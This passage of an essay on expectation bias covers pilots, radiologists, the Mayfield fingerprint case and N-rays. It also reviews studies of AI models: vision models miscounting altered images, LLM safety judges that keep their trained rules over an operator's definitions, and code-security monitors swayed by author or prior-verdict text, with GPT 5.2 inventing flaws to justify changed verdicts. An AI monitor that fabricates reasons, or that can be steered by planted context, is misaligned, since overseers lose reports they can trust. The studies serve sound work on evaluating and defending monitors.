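In usual weather, the prior more than halves the error of estimates from the cheap thermometer, but after the warm front it makes estimates from both thermometers less accurate. The person can't tell from the formula that the weather has changed, so they need to learn this some other way, as the pilots could have from the notice.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that people combine information from different senses in much the same way, discarding a cue only if they infer that it comes from a separate source.

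When there are two possibilities, such as a runway and a taxiway, the prior can be written as odds. Suppose a crew believes the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the right-hand lit surface is 28R, then sees lights that are 20 times as likely on a taxiway as on a runway. The odds are still 50 to 1 that it is the runway, so continuing would be reasonable. But three independent cues of that strength would together be 8,000 times as likely on a taxiway, which would make the odds 8 to 1 that the surface was the taxiway.

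These invented numbers illustrate two ways a crew could go wrong. It could explain away each odd cue separately and never consider them together. It could also start from the wrong odds if it didn't remember the closure, since a crew that did would expect the right-hand lit surface to be the taxiway. Under the NTSB's definition of expectation bias, people may also fail to notice some cues at all, and the formula can't correct for evidence that is left out of it.

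### Animals with an extra leg

AI models also acquire strong expectations, because their training data contains far more four-legged dogs than five-legged ones. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (May 2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues tested whether these expectations overrode what was in a picture. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, and altered well-known logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also added or removed stars or stripes on national flags and rows or columns on game boards, and removed or replaced one piece in the starting position in chess. They then asked five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the changed features.

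All five identified the unaltered subjects and answered the counting questions about them with 100% accuracy. On the altered images, which also included optical illusions and patterned grids, their average accuracy was 17%. Their accuracy was 1.0% on the birds, 2.5% on the mammals, 0.4% on the car logos and 17.6% on the shoe logos. About 76% of all answers would have been correct for the familiar version.

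The models could have scored 100% by answering from memory, so the score does not show that they could count. The pictures were probably large enough for them, since showing the same images at three sizes made little difference. The models also made similar mistakes on grids that the researchers had invented, in which one cell broke a pattern. They often answered as if that cell followed the pattern, so a model can form an expectation from the rest of an image as well as from its training.

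Adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, lowered the models' accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and removing the background raised it by 21. Asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether an animal had four legs, did not solve the problem. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but accuracy fell when the models reasoned for longer still.

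### Altered images in 2026

Newer models still have this problem, though the available results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images. Each pair had one normal image and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models chose from four possible counts, with reasoning switched off.

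| | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Among the models reported individually, Gemma-4-31B did best on altered images, at 64.6%. The figures for people are somewhat inflated because they come from a majority vote of 25 people on each image, but the gap between people and models is still very large. The rise from 17% in 2025 to about 50% does not measure progress, since the two studies used different images and questions.

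Models were worse at detecting a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of the images with parts removed and 22 to 36% of those with parts added. This resembles the earlier finding that AI monitors have difficulty detecting missing information in clinical notes.

Alzahrani and colleagues also warned the models that some images had been altered and told them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered images rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Switching on reasoning in four of the models raised it by 3.8 points. Neither change brought the models close to human accuracy.

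### Why the models give the usual number

Asking how many legs a dog has directs a model to the altered part, but it can't remove an expectation that comes from recognising the dog. A wrong answer could therefore still be an error of expectation, even though the earlier comparison of open and pointed questions would suggest a perceptual one. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question, it made almost no difference, presumably because the models could still recognise the parrot in the picture.

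They then blurred everything except the parts to be counted. This raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, as much as the warning did, which suggests that recognising the animal contributes to the mistake. The gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered images, but the blurring may not have fully hidden the animal's identity, because a leg or a feather can still reveal what kind of animal it is.

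About 77% of the errors on altered images matched the usual count. Poor counting could produce this pattern, because someone with a poor view of a dog's legs should also guess four, just as someone with an unreliable thermometer should rely on the usual temperature. This undercuts Alzahrani and colleagues' argument that the models would have given a wider range of wrong answers if they were simply bad at counting. Poor counting probably does play a part, since accuracy on the altered images fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

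The models' internal activity is better evidence that expectation matters. It contained some of the information needed for a correct answer even when the models answered incorrectly. When they gave the usual count, they placed less weight on the parts they were supposed to count, and artificially increasing that weight reduced the bias. So expectation may reduce how much the models use the relevant part of the image, much as the NTSB's definition describes for pilots.

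Xie and Alanwar tested how well six models weigh conflicting information in images and text. The models shifted weight toward the more reliable source, but only by 11 to 82% of what the ideal rule required, and many answers copied the text. Such a model may follow misleading text even when the image is clear.

They found a more extreme failure in AI models that control robots. In some training scenes, the layout always matched the task, so a robot could learn what to do without using the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the layout, one model never completed the new task. The same kind of model completed 97% of tasks in scenes where only the instruction identified the task. Another model followed the changed instruction 28% of the time. Like the captain who had never seen runway 28L dark, these models had never seen the familiar scene paired with a different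 task.

### Failing to see or failing to know

A wrong answer about a picture can also come from missing knowledge. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (July 2026) presented a way to distinguish missing knowledge from misperception. They tested four small open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on nearly 7,000 factual questions about pictures, such as which country an unnamed building is in.

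The researchers first checked whether the model recognised the subject of the picture. It had to answer yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. A model guessing at random would pass about 6% of the time. If the model passed but had answered the original question incorrectly, they asked it again with the subject's name included. A correct answer then showed that the model had stored the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture. If the answer was still wrong, they classified the fact as unknown.

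| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it and knew the fact, but did not retrieve it | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it but did not know the fact | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining answers were correct. Most failures therefore happened after the model had recognised the subject. But the proportions depend on the choice of questions, and the researchers removed any question that one of the models could answer without the picture. The categories are also approximate. For example, a model might recognise the species of a moth in a picture without perceiving a detail that matters for the answer.

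The study used ordinary pictures, so it does not show how often an expectation overrules visible evidence. But its step-by-step approach would suit the altered images. Researchers could check whether a model recognises the dog, whether it can count the same five legs detached from the dog, and whether it still answers "five" when shown the whole animal. If it succeeded with the detached legs but failed with the whole dog, poor vision or poor counting would not explain the error well.

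The right remedy depends on which failure has occurred. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to predict the type of failure from a model's internal activity before it answered. Depending on the prediction, GPT-5 then repaired the image, identified the subject, reworded the question or supplied facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, although much of the gain came from GPT-5 supplying facts that the smaller models lacked. The predictions were good at separating poor images from unfamiliar subjects, but barely better than chance at separating facts the model didn't know from facts it had failed to retrieve.

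### Safety monitors that keep to their own rules

A monitor that reads text can also rely on what it learned in training when its instructions require something else. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, published in June 2026, tested 13 models on classifying users' requests as safe or unsafe. Some requests contained slang or referred to events after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Others were in French, Arabic, Korean or Japanese, and about half of these needed local knowledge to understand.

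Explaining the new terms raised the models' average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explaining the regional terms had no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models already understood them. When the models received extra information on the requests in other languages, they kept the same verdict more than 70% of the time. They changed their verdicts about twice as often on the requests with new terms, and less often when a request used common words.

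Keeping the same verdict was not necessarily a mistake. The explanations never changed which answer was correct, so a model that was already right should have ignored them. The weighting rule also recommends relying more on prior knowledge when the material is familiar. These results show that the models had strong priors, but not that the priors were too strong.

The researchers found clearer errors when they changed the definition of "unsafe", because the correct answers then changed too. One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe, such as a request for resources on self-harm. On the requests in other languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5% on average.

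An operator could easily miss this problem, because the models were about as accurate with the ordinary definition as with no definition. A monitor that scores well on an ordinary safety test may be following similar rules it learned in training rather than the operator's. To find out, the operator would need to test it on cases where the two sets of rules give different answers.

Most of the models could follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with their training. When the researchers defined only mentions of ball sports as unsafe, most models classified every example correctly. But several, including the Claude models, got 15 to 45% wrong when the examples contained material that would normally be unsafe. Developers may have deliberately trained some safety models to resist new definitions of "unsafe", because an attacker could use a false definition to get harmful material approved.

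The most promising remedy was to remove the words "safe" and "unsafe". The researchers kept the same rules but asked the models to sort requests into categories 1 and 2. With the two new definitions, the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often, and their accuracy improved. They must have been able to apply much of the new rules all along, but the familiar labels had kept them from doing so. In the image tests, replacing "parrot" with "animal" did not help in the same way, because the parrot was still in the picture.

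## Told the answer before looking: a false fire warning and a mistaken fingerprint match

The crew of flight 759 got their wrong expectation from experience, but a reviewer can also get one from a machine or a colleague that has already given an answer. Psychologists use the term automation bias for acting on a machine's advice without checking it against other available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

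### A fire warning that the other instruments contradicted

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied both kinds of error in pilots who flew highly computerised airliners. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also help them recognise a fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut the engine down.

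The pilots did not think the message alone justified shutting down an engine, despite the danger of fire and even though the simulator's displays resembled those of a Boeing 747, which has four engines. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some pilots justified the shutdown by recalling other signs of fire that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a "phantom memory", but does not say how many pilots had one. Mosier thinks experience may make pilots more prone to such memories, because they see what they expect to see. The false memories could have formed when the warning appeared, or later, when the pilots had to explain what they had done.

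Another experiment suggests that automation contributed to such shutdowns. Aviation Today reports that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

### What an automated aid gains and costs

Skitka's team measured more directly how automation helps and harms performance, by having 80 students use a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that signaled when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

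The aid did not report six of the 100 events in the experiment. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer when the aid was silent or wrong. If those six extra errors were twice as serious as routine ones, the aid would have done more harm than good despite raising the average score.

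In a second experiment, with 144 students, the researchers tried several remedies. Neither adding a partner nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction reduced either kind of error. Students who received ordinary training made an average of 3.8 commission errors out of a possible six. Those told that they must verify every instruction made 3.3, which was not reliably better. Those who also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it made 2.6. This training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to verify when the aid gives no instruction.

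Feeling accountable might also help. Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, however, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

### Radiologists given a wrong suggestion

Experienced radiologists are less vulnerable to wrong advice than beginners, but far from immune. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), using suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Some of the suggested categories were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category, using figures from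 AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well, so a test with a reliable aid would not have shown the benefit of experience. The figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm.

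A wrong suggestion can also change where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. The radiologists' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39% in these cases, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of the misses may therefore have been perceptual errors caused by expectation.

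In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggests showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable. Skitka's results suggest that just telling people to be careful would help less than teaching them about the specific errors.

### A fingerprint from Madrid

People can also stop trusting their own first reading of the evidence once they have a likely answer. On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent the FBI an image of it. The FBI's laboratory matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day. The US Justice Department's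 Office of the Inspector General investigated the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a database of fingerprints from more than 47 million people. Such a search finds the true source of a print if that person is in the database, but it also finds the most similar prints from other people. Suppose only one finger in 100 million resembles a given print closely enough to mislead an expert. If detectives already have one suspect, the chance that any of that person's ten fingers is such a lookalike is one in 10 million. But a database of 470 million fingers would contain about five lookalikes.

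These numbers are invented, but examiners do seem to make more mistakes after computer searches. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a certification board told the Inspector General's office that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken matches in that time, all but one from a computer search. His account isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because he did not say how many correct matches came from such searches.

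Mayfield's print was exceptionally similar to Daoud's. Examiners compare the points where a ridge ends or splits, and the number of ridges between those points. The FBI's first examiner marked 15 points that seemed to match. Ten of these also roughly matched Daoud's print, while the literature contained no case of prints from different people sharing more than eight or nine.

The other five points were not on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous in the print from Madrid, and the Inspector General's office concluded that the examiner had read them into it after seeing Mayfield's print. Investigators call this circular reasoning, because the examiner uses the suspect's print to interpret the evidence, then treats that interpretation as proof that the prints match.

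The examiner's own records support this explanation. Before the search, he had entered seven points into the computer. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, and each change made the point more consistent with Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that his original reading had been right for four of the five.

The examiners also relied on even smaller details, such as pores and tiny dots between the ridges. One of them found a pair of dots "very persuasive", although the dots appeared in one of Mayfield's prints but not in another taken on the same day. None of these tiny details corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints.

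The prints also differed, and under the laboratory's rules a single unexplained difference should have prevented a match. The examiners said they had noticed several differences but believed they could explain them all. For example, they attributed the upper left part of the print to a separate touch, possibly by someone else. A flight crew could explain away odd lights one by one in the same way.

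### Colleagues who knew the verdict

Two more FBI examiners agreed with the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it. The FBI asked seven outside experts to review the case, and they concluded that knowing the first verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. They also blamed the influence of the computer match and the pressure of a high-profile case.

The Inspector General's office, however, did not find enough evidence that the way the FBI verified matches had caused this error, and it rejected the idea that the examiners had trusted the computer too much. It still considered the verification procedures a risk in future cases. Its investigation was difficult partly because the examiner who formally verified the match had not had to write down his reasons and declined to be interviewed.

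People outside the FBI who also knew its verdict disagreed about the match. A fingerprint expert chosen by Mayfield's own lawyers agreed with the FBI, although finding a mistake would have helped the defence. He later explained that he had never seen two different people's prints with eight points in common. The Spanish police told the FBI in April that they did not think the prints matched. The close resemblance could have misled the experts even if none of them had known the first verdict, but knowing the verdict may have made them less likely to question it.

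Mayfield's religion could not have influenced the original match, because no one at the laboratory knew then that he was Muslim. By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners knew his religion and knew that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The Inspector General's office concluded that these facts probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the match properly.

A second opinion is worth much less if the second reviewer follows the first. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound items. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag 1% of sound items. If the second adopts the first one's verdict in 80% of cases and judges the rest independently, both will wrongly flag 8.2%. The two verdicts will also agree more often, which will make this less reliable review look more reliable.

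### Examiners given their own old cases

In an experiment published in 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues tested whether context could change examiners' verdicts on prints they had already judged. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners did not recognise their own cases. The researchers told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case, but asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was not enough information to decide, and one still said they matched.

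Four out of five is a striking result, but the sample is tiny, and no comparison group looked at the old prints again without the misleading story. The story was also unusually strong evidence, because anyone who believed it would think they already knew the answer. The study shows that context can change an expert's verdict, but not how often ordinary case information does so.

A second experiment used more ordinary context, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. They changed 4 of 24 verdicts when given misleading context and 2 of 24 when given none. That difference could easily be due to chance. The two changes without context also show that examiners sometimes reverse their own verdicts without being misled, which makes the first experiment's lack of a comparison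 group more serious.

### Code with a different author

Researchers can test AI monitors in the same way, but with thousands of judgments. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues asked eight models to check the same pieces of code for security flaws and changed only the accompanying text. Code reviewers often receive such text, including descriptions of a change and results of earlier scans.

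They varied three things, each in two ways:

| What changed | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A principal security engineer | A newly hired junior developer |
| | A long-time contributor | A first-time contributor with a rejected patch |
| Task wording | Recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms | Missing a flaw can cause a security breach |
| | Verify that the code follows guidelines | Identify possible violations of guidelines |
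| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code "safe" | An automated analysis marked it "vulnerable" |
| | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass |

Psychologists have names for the corresponding human errors. Letting an author's reputation influence a judgment of the code is a halo effect, reacting to the wording of the task is a framing effect, and being drawn towards an earlier verdict is anchoring. Shahriar and colleagues measured the size of each effect as:

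effect = |recall with alarming text − recall with reassuring text| / recall with neutral text

The neutral text asked only whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The average effect across the eight models was 18.4% for the author, 33.2% for the task wording and 23.5% for the earlier verdict. These figures are relative, so if a model found 80% of flaws with the neutral text, an effect of 18.4% would mean a gap of about 15 percentage points.

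The formula leaves out the direction of the change, and the models did not all react the same way. The table shows the results for C and C++ code with the first version of each text. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in recall, then in the false-alarm rate, when alarming text replaced reassuring text.

| Model | Author | Task wording | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +13 / +13 | +36 / +31 | +9 / +9 |
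| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 / +16 | +20 / +23 | +25 / +20 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +22 / +23 | +26 / +30 | +28 / +24 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 / +25 | +30 / +27 | −9 / −14 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |

Newer versions have since replaced the three commercial models at the bottom of the table. GPT 5.2 found fewer flaws when an earlier analysis had marked the code "vulnerable", as if it were overcorrecting for the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about the same number of flaws whether the author was a junior developer or a security engineer, but not all the same ones. It caught 12 only when the author was a junior developer and another 15 only when the author was a security engineer. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation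 between runs.

Mentioning delays from false alarms lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral text. Mentioning a security breach made almost no difference, and the models may already have treated missing a flaw as serious. With the wording of the task, the version that encouraged flagging had the larger effect. Asking for violations raised recall by 16 points, while asking whether the code followed the guidelines lowered it by only about 4.

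### More alarms without better judgment

In every row of the table, recall and the false-alarm rate moved together by similar amounts. Across all 48 combinations of model and text for C and C++, a one-point change in recall came with a 0.99-point change in the false-alarm rate. In signal detection terms, the alarming text usually made the models more likely to report a flaw (a change in their criterion, c) without making them better at telling flawed code from sound code (their sensitivity, d').

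Equal changes in the hit and false-alarm rates also suggest that the models had little sensitivity to begin with. When the reviewer with a d' of 2.56 in the earlier example became more cautious, the hit rate fell by 22 points but the false-alarm rate fell by only 8. The two rates fall equally only when the reviewer can barely tell the items apart, or when the criterion moves through a range where the two curves are about equally high.

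The models' precision, the share of their alarms that were real, supports the first explanation. It stayed between roughly 49% and 55% on a test set that was half flawed code and half sound code, where guessing would give 50%. At 55% precision, a model that found 80% of the flaws would also flag about 65% of the sound code, a d' of only 0.44. The test was deliberately hard, because each flawed piece of code had a sound counterpart, but it does not show whether a more capable monitor would be as easily influenced.

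There are good reasons to expect that it wouldn't. Suppose an automated scanner flags 60% of flawed code and 20% of sound code. A report of "vulnerable" then triples the odds of a flaw. To make the fewest errors, a reviewer should lower c by ln(3)/d', according to the formula given earlier. That is 0.43 for a reviewer with a d' of 2.56 but about 2.5 for one with a d' of 0.44. A weak reviewer should therefore nearly always follow such a scanner, while a strong one should mostly rely on the code.

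The results for different kinds of flaw fit this. An earlier verdict changed recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that require careful reasoning about how a program runs, compared with 10 points for those with an easily recognisable pattern. Similarly, the FBI examiner misread the blurred parts of the print from Madrid.

So a change of verdict does not by itself show that a model was biased. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that a junior author or an earlier warning might justify a closer look, but they argue that a closer look at sound code should find nothing, so false alarms should not rise. That argument assumes the models could recognise sound code, and they barely could. A reviewer who trusts a scanner's report will also raise more false alarms whenever the report is wrong, and in this experiment the report was unrelated to the code.

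The statements about the harm from errors have a similar problem. Shahriar and colleagues treat the two versions as logically equivalent, but one mentions the harm from a false alarm and the other the harm from a miss. A sensible reviewer should demand more evidence when false alarms are harmful. But it is much harder to justify losing 25 points of recall to avoid some delays when a miss could lead to a security breach.

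### Reasons invented to fit the verdict

The models' reasons are better evidence of bias than their changed verdicts. GPT 5.2 judged nine flawed pieces of code safe when given the neutral text and when told that the author was junior, but called them vulnerable when told that a security engineer had written them. Scoring by verdict alone would count these as nine more flaws found, but the model identified the real flaw in only two cases and was partly right in another two. In the other five, it described a different problem.

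One of these programs could crash if a file contained two attributes with the same name. GPT 5.2 at first found no problem. When told that a security engineer had written the code, it wrongly reported that the program might use a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. Shahriar and colleagues report that all eight models sometimes gave such false reasons, but the detailed count covers only these nine cases from one model.

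This resembles the case of the pilots who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. In both cases, outside information changed the decision, and the explanation included evidence that did not exist and would have persuaded anyone who did not check it. But the pilots were recalling instruments they could no longer see, whereas the model still had the code in its context. In that respect, the model was more like the FBI examiner, who had the print in front of him and marked five points that weren't there.

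The answer format may have encouraged the models to invent reasons, because it required a location and an explanation of at most ten words. A model that called code vulnerable because of its author had to name some flaw and had little room to express doubt. Asking for a reason is still useful, because people can check whether the flaw exists. A test that scores only the verdict would count an invented flaw as a success.

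### Recording a judgment before learning the context

The simplest way to keep outside information from biasing reviewers is to withhold it from them, which is called blinding. But some information, such as a relevant clinical history, makes reviewers more accurate, so withholding it permanently could cause more errors than it prevents.

Forensic scientists proposed a compromise called sequential unmasking for DNA evidence in 2008, and Dror and others later extended it to fingerprints and other comparisons. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise that record later but must note each change, so that others can see which features were found in the crime-scene print alone and which were added after the comparison. Information that has no bearing on the prints, such as a confession or the suspect's religion,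 stays hidden throughout.

After the Mayfield case, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended two of these measures. It wanted examiners to record the features of a print before comparing it with a suspect's, and the FBI to adopt procedures for blind verification. The FBI's rules had not required the first examiner to explain why he changed five of his seven points, and he told investigators that he normally ignored his original reading once he began a comparison.

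His original reading was right about four of the five points he changed, which is the best evidence from this case for recording a judgment first. But this is a single case, and investigators examined it because it had gone wrong. In other cases, a clear print from a suspect may help an examiner interpret a blurred one correctly. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to count the correct changes as well as the mistaken ones.

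Sequential unmasking also takes time, and somebody other than the examiner has to decide what to reveal and when. This is hard because the same fact can be relevant to one question and misleading for another. A reviewer may also become attached to a judgment after recording it and give too little weight to useful information that arrives later.

An earlier verdict is a special case because it is both useful and likely to mislead. If the first reviewer is usually right, ignoring their verdict wastes information. Blind verification still uses that information, because the second reviewer judges the evidence without knowing the first verdict and somebody combines the two afterwards. If the verdicts differ, that is a reason to look again, but a second reviewer who already knows the first verdict may never disagree with it.

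### Blinding an AI monitor

Blinding is much easier with an AI monitor than with a person. An operator can delete the author's name and any earlier verdict before the monitor receives the code. The operator can also compare the monitor's answers with and without this information.

Shahriar's neutral text tests blinding because it left out the author, the costs and the earlier verdict. For four of the open models, recall was 7 to 17 points higher with the neutral text than when the text said the author was a security engineer. Recall with the neutral text was also 18 points higher for Qwen3 Coder Next, and 12 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, than when the text said an earlier analysis had marked the code "safe".

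False alarms generally rose too, so blinding mainly undid a shift in how readily the models reported flaws, rather than making them better reviewers. But Qwen3 Coder Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to find slightly more flaws when the text mentioned an author, whether expert or beginner, than when it mentioned none.

Making an earlier approval less explicit is a partial remedy. In five models, replacing "marked safe" with "passed the pre-merge security checks" reduced the effect of a reassuring verdict on recall by an average of 63%. The same change did not weaken the effect of an alarming verdict. Removing the verdict altogether is simpler and should work better, unless the monitor needs the details of the earlier report.

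The experiments by Tian's and Kudum's teams, described earlier, also support withholding some information from a monitor. But neither team tested whether the monitor should receive that information after recording a first judgment.

Shahriar's experiment did not test this either, and it could not measure what a model loses through blinding. It paired every piece of code with both good and bad reports, so the reports contained no information about whether the code was flawed. In practice, blinding can remove useful information, because real scan reports are often right and some developers write safer code than others.

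A test of sequential unmasking would need reports from a real scanner. The monitor would first judge the code without the scanner's report, recording a risk score and the location of any flaw. It would then receive the report and could revise its answer, giving a reason for each change. Researchers could compare this with giving the monitor everything at once, and with using software to combine the monitor's blind score with the scanner's result. They would need to measure d' as well as recall, and to check whether each reported flaw was really in the code.

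## N-rays: scientists who saw what they had predicted

A misleading expectation can also come from the reviewer's own theory. Scientists often design an experiment because they expect a particular outcome, and then read the result themselves. In 1903, this led René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, to announce a form of radiation that does not exist.

### Rays at the limit of visibility

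Physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and several other kinds of radiation since, so one more was plausible. Blondlot was testing whether X-rays are polarised, meaning that they vibrate in a preferred direction. He put a small electric spark in their path and judged by eye how its brightness changed as he turned it. The spark also seemed to brighten when he used a quartz prism to bend the rays towards it. Nobody had managed to bend X-rays with a prism, so he concluded that these were different rays and named them N-rays, after the city of Nancy. Later he also used screens coated with calcium sulphide, which glow faintly in the dark and supposedly glowed a little more when N-rays struck them.

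In his collected papers, *"N" Rays* (1905), Blondlot calculates how strongly quartz bends the rays and gets 2.93 with one lens and 2.942 with another. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because he found the focus by looking for the brightest spark, and after the first lens he could work out where the focus should be for the second.

Other scientists soon reported seeing the rays. Most of these scientists were French, according to *September 1904*, a history by the American Physical Society. One, Augustin Charpentier, reported that rabbits, frogs and the human brain gave off N-rays, and he hoped to use the rays to image internal organs. The Spectator (1907) reported 176 original papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906. Many physicists who repeated the experiments saw nothing, and Blondlot's supporters replied that these physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough.

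Blondlot's instructions made this reply hard to refute, because under them any failure to see the effect counted against the observer rather than the rays. He wrote that observers must not look straight at the light, must "play an absolutely passive part" and would need practice, and that some people never succeeded. Looking slightly to one side is reasonable advice, because the eye detects dim light better away from the centre of vision. But he also held that the rays made a screen brighter for someone directly in front of it and dimmer for someone at a steep angle, so two witnesses who disagreed could both be right.

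### Wood's changes in the dark

Robert Wood, an American physicist who had failed to detect N-rays in his own laboratory, visited Blondlot's in 1904. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter Wood then sent to *Nature*. Wood could not see any of the effects, so he tested whether the people who saw them could tell when he had changed something.

| Claimed effect | What Wood did | What the observers reported |
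|---|---|---|
| A hand in the path of the rays dims the spark | Moved his hand in and out, or kept it still | Changes unrelated to his hand |
| A prism spreads the rays into a pattern of brighter and darker points | Secretly removed the prism | The same pattern |
| The prism bends the rays to one side | Placed its edge to the left or right | The wrong side in all three trials |
| A steel file near the eyes makes a dim clock face clearer | Secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood | The clock face still became clearer |

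The observers seem to have had a sensitivity (d' in signal detection theory) of about zero, because their reports did not depend on whether the supposed cause was present. Wood gave few counts, though, and someone guessing the side of the prism would get all three trials wrong one time in eight. The experimenters also found the usual pattern when the prism was missing, which is stronger evidence. They blamed fatigue for their wrong answers about the prism's position, but fatigue would not explain this result.

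Wood admitted that he arrived "in a doubting frame of mind", so his own expectations may have affected what he saw. This does not weaken the evidence from his hidden changes, which tested the observers' reports rather than his own eyesight.

Blondlot's photographs were harder to dismiss, because a photographic plate records light regardless of what the experimenter expects. They showed a brighter spark when N-rays were supposedly present. But Wood noticed that the experimenter moved the plate by hand every five seconds, to expose one image with the rays and another without. The experimenter knew which image was which, and holding the plate slightly longer on one side would have made that image brighter. The spark's brightness also varied by about 25% on its own. Wood proposed a blinded test, in which the person exposing the plates would not know whether a screen meant to block the rays was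 in place.

After the letter appeared, the French Academy of Sciences received only one more report confirming N-rays. Blondlot continued to study them for years.

He and his colleagues may really have seen the changes they described. A flickering spark changes brightness often, so someone who expects it to brighten at a certain moment can easily find a change that fits. As with the cheap thermometer in the earlier example, the observation was so poor that their conclusion depended mostly on their prior, which was wrong.

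### Rats with a false pedigree

Wood showed that the observers were wrong, but not that their expectations had caused the error. To test the effect of an expectation, researchers have to assign it to people at random. The psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode did this with 12 psychology students, each of whom had to teach five rats to run a maze. All the rats were of the same strain. According to Rosenthal, six students were told that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six were told that theirs were likely to be bad at mazes for genetic reasons.

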